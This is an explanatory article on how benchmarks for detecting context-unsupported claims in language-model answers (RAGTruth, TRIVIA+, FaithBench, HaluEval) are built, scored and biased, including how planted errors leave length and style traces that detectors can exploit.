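# Benchmarks for detecting hallucinations against a supplied context: how they are built and what detector scores on them show

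## What does a hallucination benchmark with a supplied context measure?

A language model often has to answer from supplied documents, such as a contract, a news story or a few web pages. Its answer usually follows the documents, but sometimes it includes, in the same fluent tone, a claim that they contradict or don't contain. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination, and they build programs called detectors that report whether an answer contains one. They test these detectors on a benchmark, which is a collection of answers whose hallucinations someone has already marked.

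The context is the set of documents supplied to the language model. The most common setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model uses these passages to write its answer. They give it up-to-date material, but its answer can still depart from them.

### One item from RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers from six language models, with the hallucinations marked by hand. In one item, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a retrieved passage, 3D ultrasounds give good pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. One tip in the model's answer, to wait until at least 17 weeks for a scan that shows the baby's sex, matches the passage. Another recommends a 3D ultrasound "between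 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked that phrase as an "Evident Conflict" and noted that the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures.

The item consists of a context, an answer, a marked stretch of the answer (a span) and a label for the span. The error is small. Both numbers in the marked phrase occur in the passage, but the model attached the wider range to the wrong claim. A detector that only looked up the answer's numbers in the context would not flag the error, and a lenient reader might accept it too.

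### Support is not truth

The annotators compared the answer with the passage and did not judge whether 24 to 30 weeks is sound medical advice. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, uses "faithfulness" for agreement with a supplied source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. An answer can have either property without the other.

A claim can be true and still count as a hallucination if the supplied context doesn't support it. The annotation guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) include the example of an answer that introduces Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer. He does hold that post, but the article in the context calls him only "Docter", so the right label is "Not Mentioned". Conversely, if an answer repeats a well-known falsehood that the article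 contains, the annotator must choose "Supported".

Niu and colleagues give a practical reason for this strictness. They say that language models often get detailed facts wrong when they supply them from memory, partly because the memory is out of date, and that RAG applications usually instruct the model not to add such facts. They separately tagged unsupported spans that may well be true, which make up 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans (13.5%). In question answering, the share ranges from a quarter to over a third, depending on which model wrote the answers. A detector that caught every false statement and nothing else would therefore miss a good part of what RAGTruth counts as hallucination.

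A hallucination, in this setting, is content in an answer that the context contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true. That definition joins two rather different errors:

- A contradiction conflicts with something in the context. In RAGTruth's restaurant data, a record shows that a restaurant takes no reservations, and the answer says it takes them.
- An unsupported addition has nothing in the context to conflict with. The record lists takeout, and the answer offers "takeout and delivery".

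Papers use different names for contradictions and unsupported additions. Niu and colleagues call them "conflict" and "baseless information", and divide each into evident and subtle cases. Chen and colleagues call them "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. In RAGTruth, unsupported additions far outnumber contradictions, especially in question answering.

The border between an addition and a fair inference is blurry. One of RAGTruth's examples of a subtle addition is a recipe in which "onions" became "cooked onions", which could also be read as a fair inference. RAGTruth's definition of a subtle addition includes "inferred details", but its prompt for automatic detectors allows anything that can be inferred from the source. Chen and colleagues instruct annotators to count whatever follows by reasoning from the article as supported. They accept, for example, that a company "handles fulfillment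 logistics" when the article only describes it picking, packing and shipping products.

### What detectors take as input

Detectors differ first of all in what they look at, and some never compare the answer with the context directly.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. When the first text is the context and the second is a sentence of the answer, "neither" corresponds to an unsupported addition. A fine-tuned classifier takes the same two texts but learns the task from labelled examples. For instance, Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on part of RAGTruth to output the hallucinated spans of an answer.

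An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the comparison. Chen and colleagues' prompt contains the article, the question and the answer, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a verdict of hallucination or no hallucination. This method needs no training and works on answers from any source, but each check requires a call to a large model.

Agreement between repeated samples is a more roundabout signal. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model which has learned a fact will repeat it, while invented details will change from one attempt to the next. Their method works as follows:

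1. Put the same prompt to the model N more times, with random sampling. (They used N = 20.)
2. For each sentence of the original answer, check it against each new sample. In one version a language model does the checking; a sample that supports the sentence counts 0, and one that does not counts 1.
3. Average the N values. A sentence near 1 is probably a hallucination.

They designed this method for questions with no context, and tested it on encyclopedia-style articles that GPT-3 wrote from memory. On RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues sampled three extra answers from the same model and used those as the reference. The passage then affects the check only through its effect on the samples. If a model makes the same mistake about the ultrasound passage every time, the samples agree and the check misses the error. Belikova and Rykov therefore call consistency an indirect proxy for support.

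Using token probabilities takes less computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every candidate. After "Lionel Messi is a", most of the probability might fall on "footballer"; after "John Smith is a", it spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model picks is close to a guess. Manakul and colleagues score a sentence by the average or maximum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of the token that the model wrote. An alternative is the entropy at each position, −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many tokens. However, improbable wording does not necessarily mean that a claim is unsupported. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) observe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that sentence probability also depends heavily on length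 and on how common the words are.

Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. They fed a model simple statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and a false version that gave the number as 34. They recorded the activations of one layer and trained a small neural network to predict which statements were true. On topics the network had not seen in training, its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Azaria and Mitchell say their target is truth "without respect to a specific input". SAPLMA is therefore designed to detect false statements, while a RAG benchmark tests whether a detector can tell if the supplied context supports a response. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) nevertheless includes a score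 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector on internal signals specifically for RAG. It combines two measurements:

- The External Context Score concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is writing. For each head, the method takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention, averages their final-layer representations, and computes how similar that average is to the representation of the new token. A low score suggests that the context is not getting through.
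- The Parametric Knowledge Score concerns feed-forward layers, where much of what a model learned in training seems to be stored. The method decodes the model's internal state into next-token probabilities before and after such a layer, and measures how far the two distributions differ. A high score suggests that the layer has added a lot from memory.

A low first score together with a high second one counts as evidence of hallucination. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores on clean answers than on hallucinated ones. However, classifying individual answers as clean or hallucinated is harder than finding a difference between the two groups' averages.

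In practice, the detectors researchers can use depend on their access to the model's internals. Judges, entailment models and fine-tuned classifiers need only text, so they work on closed commercial models. Probes and attention measures need an open model. Researchers can run a closed model's answer through a second, open model and use its activations, but that model did not write the answer. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report this substitution.

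### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a benchmark has ten answers, and a detector gives each a score between 0 and 1, higher meaning more suspicious. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Benchmark label | Detector score | Flagged at cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.95 | yes |
| B | hallucinated | 0.80 | yes |
| C | clean | 0.70 | yes |
| D | hallucinated | 0.60 | yes |
| E | clean | 0.55 | yes |
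| F | clean | 0.40 | no |
| G | hallucinated | 0.35 | no |
| H | clean | 0.30 | no |
| I | clean | 0.20 | no |
| J | clean | 0.10 | no |

Prevalence is the share of answers labeled "hallucinated", here 4 in 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The detector flags five answers, and three of them are hallucinated, so its precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. It flags three of the four, missing G because G scores below the cut-off, so its recall is 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A program that flags all ten answers gets an F1 of 0.57 on this table, which depends only on the prevalence.

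AUROC (some papers write AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random clean one. The table allows 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83; chance is 0.5. If the cut-off drops to 0.33, the detector also catches G but wrongly flags F. F1 rises to 0.73, while AUROC doesn't change. A judge that answers only yes or no barely ranks the answers, so Chen and colleagues use precision, recall and F1 as their main measures.

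### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

It is tempting to treat 0.67 as a property of the detector, as one might treat the top speed of a car. Belikova and Rykov write it instead as S(d; B), the score of detector d on benchmark B, and they define a benchmark by six components, B = (D, p, g, L, λ, μ). For RAGTruth these are:

- D, the distribution of instances: questions, business records and news stories, with answers from six models of 2023.
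- p, the provenance of the errors: natural, meaning that the models made them while trying to do the task. Other benchmarks use planted errors, which someone puts in on purpose.
- g, the unit that carries the label: a span, from which a label for the whole answer follows.
- L, the set of possible labels: evident or subtle, conflict or baseless information.
- λ, the rule by which annotators assign labels, including the rule that true but unsupported claims count.
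- μ, the metric.

An instance is then a question x, an answer y, the available evidence E (here, the context) and the correct label ℓ. The score is

S(d; B) = the average over D of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ), where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

The symbol Π stands for whatever converts the detector's output into the form that the benchmark requires. In the table above, Π was the cut-off at 0.5. For a detector that lists suspicious spans, on a benchmark with one label per answer, Π might be the rule that any span at all means "hallucinated". (The formula is a little tidier than practice: accuracy is an average over single answers, but F1 and AUROC come from the whole set at once. The dependence on B is the same.)

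A benchmark's hallucination count can depend heavily on its labeling rules. Some fields in RAGTruth's business records hold the value "null", meaning unknown, and language models often write as if it meant "no". Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination and tagged the cases. They make up 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's descriptions of businesses, or 59%. Under the opposite rule, the same descriptions would have only 145 marked spans.

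Changing the unit, g, and μ with it can also change a detector's score. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to list the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth's test answers. Its F1 was 63.4% for identifying which answers contained hallucinations, but 28.3% on the same test set for character-level overlap between its spans and the annotators' spans.

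## How are such benchmarks built?

Benchmark builders choose contexts and a task, obtain answers, decide which answers to label, and decide what unit of text each label applies to. Many of these choices are shaped by the expense of annotators' time. Niu and colleagues, who built RAGTruth, and Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark TRIVIA+ appeared at a conference in July 2026, made different choices at almost every step.

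### Choosing the contexts

Builders rarely write contexts themselves. They usually take them from older datasets for reading comprehension or summarization, which already pair texts with questions or reference answers. Niu and colleagues used three kinds of source for RAGTruth:

- Questions and web passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset that grew out of web searches. They sampled at random, but kept only questions about daily life and only three retrieved passages per question.
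- Records of restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp's open dataset, in JSON, a text format made of named fields. They kept eight fields (parking, reservations, outdoor seating, Wi-Fi, takeout, suitability for groups, music and ambience) and added up to three customer reviews.
- News stories, partly from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and partly from recent articles on a news platform.

They limited the questions, passages and fields to make annotation easier, so the contexts are short. Chen and colleagues counted a median of about 1,200 characters per context in the question-answering part and a maximum of about 2,800, which an annotator can read in a few minutes. This part therefore doesn't test whether a detector can find one relevant sentence in a long document.

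For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and reference texts from the datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. The median context has 2,800 characters, but the mean is 9,300 and the longest has 94,000, or roughly 15,000 words. About 30% of the items (983 of 3,224) have contexts longer than 5,000 characters. TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth both use material from MS MARCO, so good results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

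Builders can also choose contexts that are likely to make a model hallucinate. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of summaries built on a public leaderboard that the company Vectara runs to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. Its passages come from six older datasets, and some were written specifically to trick a model. One such passage describes "Hourglass" as a song by the duo Disclosure, and then describes Hourglass as James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o's summary wrongly put the song on the album.

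Bao and colleagues also removed passages that were hard for annotators. After a pilot run, they dropped some that contradicted themselves because of errors in the original datasets, and some that required knowledge of European sports terms. Later they dropped passages with stray image captions or advertisements. This was sensible for an annotation project, but a search system in ordinary use will return pages that contain captions and advertisements, and FaithBench can't show how well a detector works on them.

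### Choosing the task

Niu and colleagues used a different prompt for each kind of context. For questions, they told the model to rely strictly on the three passages and gave it a sentence to use if the passages did not contain the answer. For businesses, they asked for an objective overview of 100 to 200 words that covered the customer reviews, and told the model not to make up information. For news, they only set a word limit.

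The share of hallucinated answers is 29.1% for questions, 29.8% for news summaries and 68.6% for business descriptions. The descriptions contain 65% of all marked spans in RAGTruth (9,290 of 14,289). Niu and colleagues trace many of these spans to the JSON data, especially times and attributes, which the models handled inconsistently. An overall score on RAGTruth therefore depends a good deal on how well a detector handles the business descriptions.

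TRIVIA+ has only question answering, but its hallucination rate also varies with the type of question. DROP's questions require discrete reasoning over a paragraph, such as counting or arithmetic. Half of the answers to them contain a hallucination, compared with 14.4% for CovidQA. Since DROP is also the largest part of the dataset, with 1,339 answers, it contributes about 60% of the hallucinated answers. CovidQA has 139 answers, and only about 20 of them are hallucinated. That is very few for judging whether a detector works on medical text, even though Chen and colleagues list coverage of several domains among the benchmark's strengths.

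### Obtaining answers with errors in them

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues put every prompt to six models of 2023: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-chat, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They collected one answer from each:

| Task | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | 5,934 |
| Business descriptions | 1,033 | 6,198 |
| News summaries | 943 | 5,658 |
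| Total | 2,965 | 17,790 |

Every model answered the same prompts, so differences in their hallucination rates do not come from the prompts. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 66%. Mistral and the three Llama models together wrote 89% of the hallucinated answers in the dataset, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns mostly from mistakes that open models made in 2023.

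Chen and colleagues used Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model for TRIVIA+. They cannot name the commercial model for legal reasons, but say it has more than 150 billion parameters and came out in 2024. The three models' hallucination rates are 41.2%, 42.6% and 18.4%, respectively. Here too the strongest model made the fewest errors, which leaves a benchmark builder with fewer hallucinations to label.

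Nobody told any of these models to make mistakes. Belikova and Rykov distinguish benchmarks like these from two other groups, which they call "semi-natural" and "synthetic". In plainer terms, there are three ways to get hallucinations into a dataset:

- Natural errors: a model does an ordinary task, and annotators look for mistakes afterwards.
- Induced errors: a model still makes its own mistakes, but the builder has altered or selected the conditions to make them more likely.
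- Planted errors: the builder edits a mistake into a text, or instructs a model to write a wrong answer.

Natural errors most closely resemble those a detector will encounter in use. Niu and colleagues argue that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. But natural errors can take a lot of reading to find. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, GPT-4 hallucinated in only 48 of 989 answers. Two annotators read every answer, which comes to about 41 readings per hallucinated answer. The builder also can't choose which kinds of error appear. If the models rarely confuse two people with similar names, the benchmark will contain few such confusions, and a detector's score will be weak evidence of whether it can catch them.

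**Induced errors** are a compromise. Belikova and Rykov give the example of PsiloQA, which withheld the context that a model needed to answer a question. The model had to rely on memory or guess, and it produced the mistakes itself. HaluEval-Wild instead selected real user queries that were likely to make models fail.

HalluRAG is another example, as described in *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026). Its questions come from Wikipedia passages, and several language models answered them with either relevant or irrelevant chunks of Wikipedia in the prompt. Real search systems also return the wrong passage, but here the builder decides how often that happens. Belikova and Rykov warn that such datasets overrepresent the failures that the chosen condition produces, and shouldn't be treated as an unbiased sample of a task. A detector could do well on PsiloQA by recognising answers from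 memory, and still miss errors that a model makes when it has the right passage but misreads it.

FaithEval is a borderline case of a synthetic benchmark. Its builders created contexts that are inconsistent, don't contain the answer, or contradict common knowledge. Belikova and Rykov count it as synthetic because the adverse evidence was made deliberately, but an altered context can also lead a model to make its own mistake. Specifying whether the builder altered the context or the answer is usually more informative than debating the category.

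**Planted errors** give the builder the most control. HADES replaces a few words in its texts by masking them and letting a language model fill the gaps. FAVA-Bench contains factual errors of specified kinds. The wrong answers in the question-answering set of HaluEval (2023) were made by prompting GPT-3.5-turbo to hallucinate and then filtering its output. The set has 20,000 items, half of them hallucinated. Its questions come from HotpotQA and require combining several facts. The median context is only 321 characters long.

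There are good reasons to build a dataset this way:

- *Control.* With an edited text, the builder knows where the error is and what stood there before. It is possible to test a detector on two versions of an answer that differ in a single date.
- *Coverage.* Someone who needs 500 wrong dosages can make 500 wrong dosages, without waiting for models to produce them. The builder can also set the share of hallucinated answers, as in HaluEval's even split.
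- *Cost.* The instruction or the edit supplies the label, so nobody has to read thousands of clean answers to find a few bad ones.

A test with planted errors may well be the best way to check whether a detector can catch a changed number. It is a worse guide to how many hallucinations the detector will catch in practice, because the errors follow the builder's procedure and are often much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues also point out that a model may fail to hallucinate when told to, so builders who use a model to plant errors have less control over the labels than it seems.

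Detectors tested on the same named benchmark may face different kinds of error. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists HaluEval among its seven test sets. In its general setup, each language model writes its own answer to a question, and the label depends on whether that answer agrees in meaning with a reference answer. If this setup was applied to HaluEval, as the paper's description suggests, *CHORD* used HaluEval's questions without its planted wrong answers. Its score would then measure something different from a score on those planted answers. The labels would also differ, because agreement with a reference answer is not the same as support from a context.

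### Selecting which answers to label

Niu and colleagues had annotators label every answer they collected. This is simple but expensive, so other builders first look for answers that seem worth paying to label.

Chen and colleagues used ROUGE for this purpose. ROUGE measures how much of their wording two texts share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. They expected that an answer with little overlap with the reference answer would be more likely to contain a hallucination. The main text of their paper describes the procedure as follows:

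1. Put the questions from the five datasets to the commercial model.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers, and keep the cases with a ROUGE score below 0.1.
3. Give the same contexts and questions to Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B.
4. Send each context and question to the annotators with all three answers.

The appendix of the TRIVIA+ paper describes the filter slightly differently from the main text. In this version, the filter compared *each* model's answer with the reference and gave priority to the lowest scores. The published numbers fit the appendix better. Three answers per question should give about the same number from every model, but TRIVIA+ has 1,686 answers from Mixtral, 1,006 from the commercial model and 532 from Gemma. Under the main text's account, the filter selected questions on which the commercial model departed from the reference, and the other models' answers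 were included unfiltered, whereas under the appendix's account the answers from all three models were filtered.

Either way, the filter left the answers as the models wrote them, so Chen and colleagues call the hallucinations "organic", meaning natural. That is accurate for each answer, but the collection is not a natural sample. They say the selection raised the share of hallucinated answers to about 35% (1,123 of 3,224). Because that share depends on the filter as well as the models, it can't be used to estimate how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

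The filter also affects the mix of errors. If a model repeats the reference answer almost word for word and adds one detail that the context doesn't contain, the answer shares too many words with the reference to pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ may underrepresent such subtle hallucinations. Low overlap is also only a rough sign of hallucination, since an answer can differ from the reference and still agree with the context. About 65% of the labelled answers turned out to be supported.

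To see whether the filter had made detection easier, Chen and colleagues divided the answers into two bins by ROUGE score and compared the AUROC of three detectors:

| | ROUGE below 0.01 | ROUGE from 0.01 to below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers hallucinated | 37% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.791 | 0.772 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.722 | 0.722 |

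The differences are at most about 0.05, and the paper concludes that the filter does not favour hallucinations that are easy to detect. The table can't quite support that conclusion. Both bins lie below the cut-off of 0.1, so the table compares answers with very little overlap to answers with slightly more. It contains none of the high-overlap answers that the filter was meant to remove, which are the ones in question. Within this narrow range, two of the three detectors did a little worse in the bin with more overlap. A direct check would need a random sample of answers from above the cut-off, labelled by the same annotators. The table does show that the filter served its main purpose, since hallucinations are almost twice as common in the lower bin.

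Bao and colleagues selected for difficulty, arguing that annotators add little by labelling obvious hallucinations, which programs can already find. They ran five popular detectors (two models from Google, one from Vectara, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges) over the leaderboard's summaries. Each passage had ten summaries, one from each of ten models in eight families. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept the 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries. They then removed noisy passages, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

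This is an efficient way to find cases that current detectors get wrong, but it also affects the results. If five detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so the low scores of those same detectors on FaithBench are partly a result of how the summaries were selected. If all five miss the hallucination in a summary, that summary does not count as challenging, and it can enter the benchmark only if at least seven other summaries of the same passage do count as challenging. The benchmark therefore probably underrepresents the most worrying errors for a user, those that no available program detects. Bao and colleagues caution that the rankings of language models and of detectors on FaithBench may not hold for summaries in general.

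### Choosing the unit and the labels

The last decision is what to attach a label to. An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much depends on it. The context gives the dates and place of the Battle of Gettysburg, and mentions that it had the largest number of casualties of the war, but not how many. A model's answer has three sentences:

1. The battle was fought from July 1 to July 3, 1863.
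2. It took place near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and resulted in over 50,000 casualties.
3. Many regard it as the turning point of the Civil War.

Only the casualty figure lacks support. A benchmark that labels whole answers would mark this one as hallucinated. A benchmark that labels sentences would mark one of the three, even though that sentence also states the place correctly. Span labels would mark only the words about casualties. A claim-level benchmark would first split the answer into claims, perhaps four, and mark one as unsupported. Belikova and Rykov note that the result then depends on how the answer is split, because that determines the number of claims.

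Sentence labels are easy to combine into a label for the whole answer, but hard to recover from it. TRIVIA+ labels each sentence "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary", the last for remarks that don't bear on the question. Two to six annotators labelled each sentence, depending on how much they agreed and on the annotation round, and the majority decided. The whole answer then takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so the Gettysburg answer counts as hallucinated. This rule gives longer answers more chances to fail. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers would count as hallucinated.

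Converting sentence labels into token labels takes guesswork. GPT-4o labelled HalluRAG's answers sentence by sentence. To test a detector that scores single tokens, Furumai and colleagues marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the Gettysburg answer, this would penalise a detector for accepting "near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania", which the context supports. RAGTruth avoids this problem because its annotators marked spans. Two of them labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably.

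The set of labels matters as much as the unit. In FaithBench, annotators could mark a span as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". A benign hallucination is an addition that a reader would accept, such as "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden". FaithBench treats benign cases as clean when scoring detectors. In TRIVIA+, an answer counts as hallucinated if it adds a detail missing from the context, such as Pete Docter's job title. A detector that flags harmless but unsupported additions would therefore be marked right on TRIVIA+ and wrong on FaithBench.

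The share of summaries counted as hallucinated also depends on which labels are included. In FaithBench, the average across ten models is 57% if only unwanted hallucinations count, 67% if questionable ones are added, and 77% if benign ones are added too. Because of how Bao and colleagues selected the passages, none of these figures is an ordinary hallucination rate.

The main choices behind five of these benchmarks are as follows. (HaluEval refers to its question-answering set.)

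| Benchmark | Contexts | Answers | Source of labels | Prevalence | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Web passages, Yelp records, news; median 1,200 characters in the question-answering part | Natural, from six models of 2023 | Two people per answer, a third if needed | 43% | Span |
| TRIVIA+ | Five question-answering datasets; median 2,800 characters, longest 94,000 | Natural, from three models, selected by low ROUGE | Two to six people per sentence | 35% | Sentence |
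| FaithBench | Passages from six datasets, some written as traps; half have 106 to 380 words | Ten models, selected by detector disagreement | Two or three people per summary | 57% to 77%, depending on the labels counted | Span |
| HalluRAG | Relevant or irrelevant Wikipedia chunks | Induced in part, from several models | GPT-4o | – | Sentence |
| HaluEval | HotpotQA; median 321 characters | Wrong answers planted by GPT-3.5-turbo | The construction itself | 50% | Whole answer |

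## Why are planted hallucinations easier to detect?

The clearest evidence that planted hallucinations are easier to detect comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran the same detectors on planted and natural errors. The planted errors were wrong answers in HaluEval that GPT-3.5 had been told to write. The natural ones came from the question-answering part of RAGTruth and from their own dataset, TRIVIA+. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, separately on each dataset's training set. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, as an LLM judge and as the sampling model for SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against repeated samples.

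| Detector | Measure | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| LLM judge | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| | AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT | F1 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| | AUROC | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes on HaluEval and many on the other two datasets. Chen and colleagues conclude that errors written on instruction are easier to detect and make for "deceptive benchmarks". But the three datasets also differ in ways other than the origin of their errors.

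### What else differs between the datasets

One difference is prevalence. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% in the RAGTruth test set (calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy in the paper). F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the detector works equally well.

The LLM judge, for example, caught 87% of the hallucinated answers in HaluEval and 86% of those in RAGTruth. By the same arithmetic, it wrongly flagged about 24% of the clean answers in HaluEval and 20% in RAGTruth. So it did about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's planted ones. Its F1 still fell by 0.2, because RAGTruth has far more clean answers for it to flag by mistake. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is nearly the same on the two datasets.

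The fine-tuned model's AUROC does fall, from 0.999 to 0.871 and 0.777, so prevalence can't explain its losses.

Differences in context length probably explain little of the gap. HaluEval's longest context, at 1,557 characters, is shorter than most in TRIVIA+, but the fine-tuned model's F1 was still only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ items with contexts under 1,000 characters.

The amount of training data is harder to rule out. HaluEval's question-answering set is about six times as large as TRIVIA+, and Chen and colleagues had to drop the longest 16% of the TRIVIA+ training items. The questions and the typical answers differ as well. (Chen and colleagues also chose the fine-tuned model's cut-off on the test set, which flatters its F1, but they did so on every dataset.)

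This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting. That would require collecting equal numbers of natural and planted errors for the same questions and contexts, then training the same classifier on each set. But HaluEval is far easier than RAGTruth for a model trained on labelled examples, and no easier for a judge without that training. This suggests that the labelled examples contain something useful that has little to do with checking an answer against its context.

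### Two authors, two styles

The likeliest candidate is style. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took each right answer, like the question, from HotpotQA. These answers are often just a name or a number, such as "U.S. Highway 60". They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the supporting text and the right answer, with an instruction to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instruction offered four ways of going wrong:

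- contradict the supporting text
- misunderstand the question
- answer at the wrong level of detail
- draw a conclusion that the text doesn't support

GPT-3.5 wrote two wrong answers to each question, under two versions of the instruction, and then picked the more plausible one.

As a result, the label also identifies the source of the answer, which is HotpotQA for clean answers and GPT-3.5 for hallucinated ones. A classifier can get the labels right by learning to recognise GPT-3.5's phrasing, without using the context. Suppose the right answer to a question about a politician's party is "Conservative", and the planted answer is "He was a member of the Labour Party". (The sentence is invented, but the two parties come from one of HaluEval's items.) The classifier can learn to flag the planted answer just because it is a full sentence.

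Length is the easiest of these traces to measure. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) found that HaluEval's planted answers average 66 characters and its clean answers 14. About 90% of the clean answers are shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the planted ones. Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, which sells hallucination detection, and were arguing for their own benchmarks, but anyone with the dataset can check these counts.

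These figures imply that a detector that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the planted answers and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of planted and clean answers, its F1 would be 2 × 0.95 / (2 × 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.93. That is higher than the 0.825 of the LLM judge, which reads the context, even though this rule uses only the answer's length.

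Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-3.5 to make the wrong answer no more than about five words longer than the right one. But five extra words are a lot when the right answer has two, and the averages suggest that GPT-3.5 often exceeded the limit.

Other datasets have similar gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, each with one hallucinated and one clean answer. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the clean ones 35. Some clean answers are a single word, but no hallucinated answer is shorter than 28 words, so a detector could label every answer below that length clean without missing a hallucination.

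A difference in length doesn't prove that hallucinations were planted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that Mistral's wrong answers also tend to be longer than its right ones, even when it wasn't prompted to make mistakes. Planting can add to a difference that already exists, and the builder may not notice.

Chen and colleagues did not test which features the fine-tuned Mistral-7B had learned, so how far it relied on style is an inference. They plotted the answers using a language model's numerical representations, reduced to two dimensions. HaluEval's hallucinated answers stood apart from the clean ones, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with them. But the researchers used the training labels to fit the plot, so it mostly confirms that the labels can be learned. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on the answers without the contexts. If its F1 stayed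 near 0.996, it would not need the contexts to reach that score.

### Easy for which detector?

Li and colleagues wanted HaluEval to be difficult, and language models did find it difficult in 2023. The models were shown one answer at a time and asked whether it contained a hallucination. In question answering, GPT-3.5 was right 62.6% of the time and Claude 2 69.8%, while GPT-3, at 49.2%, did no better than chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the planted answers were hard to spot because they closely resembled the right ones.

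Both findings can be true. GPT-3.5 selected the planted answers for plausibility, which makes them difficult for a detector that judges their content. But that selection did not match their length or phrasing to the clean answers, so a classifier trained on examples could find them easily.

How easily errors are detected also depends on how they are planted. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that uses embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings) to measure how close an answer is in meaning to the context. In one test, the researchers planted errors by swapping answers between questions. The swapped answers were usually about something else entirely, and the detector separated them without flagging any clean answers. On HaluEval, the same kind of detector flagged every clean answer. HaluEval's errors are also planted, so although the paper presents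 this as a contrast between synthetic and "real" hallucinations, the result shows that one way of planting errors can leave an obvious trace for a given detector and another can leave none.

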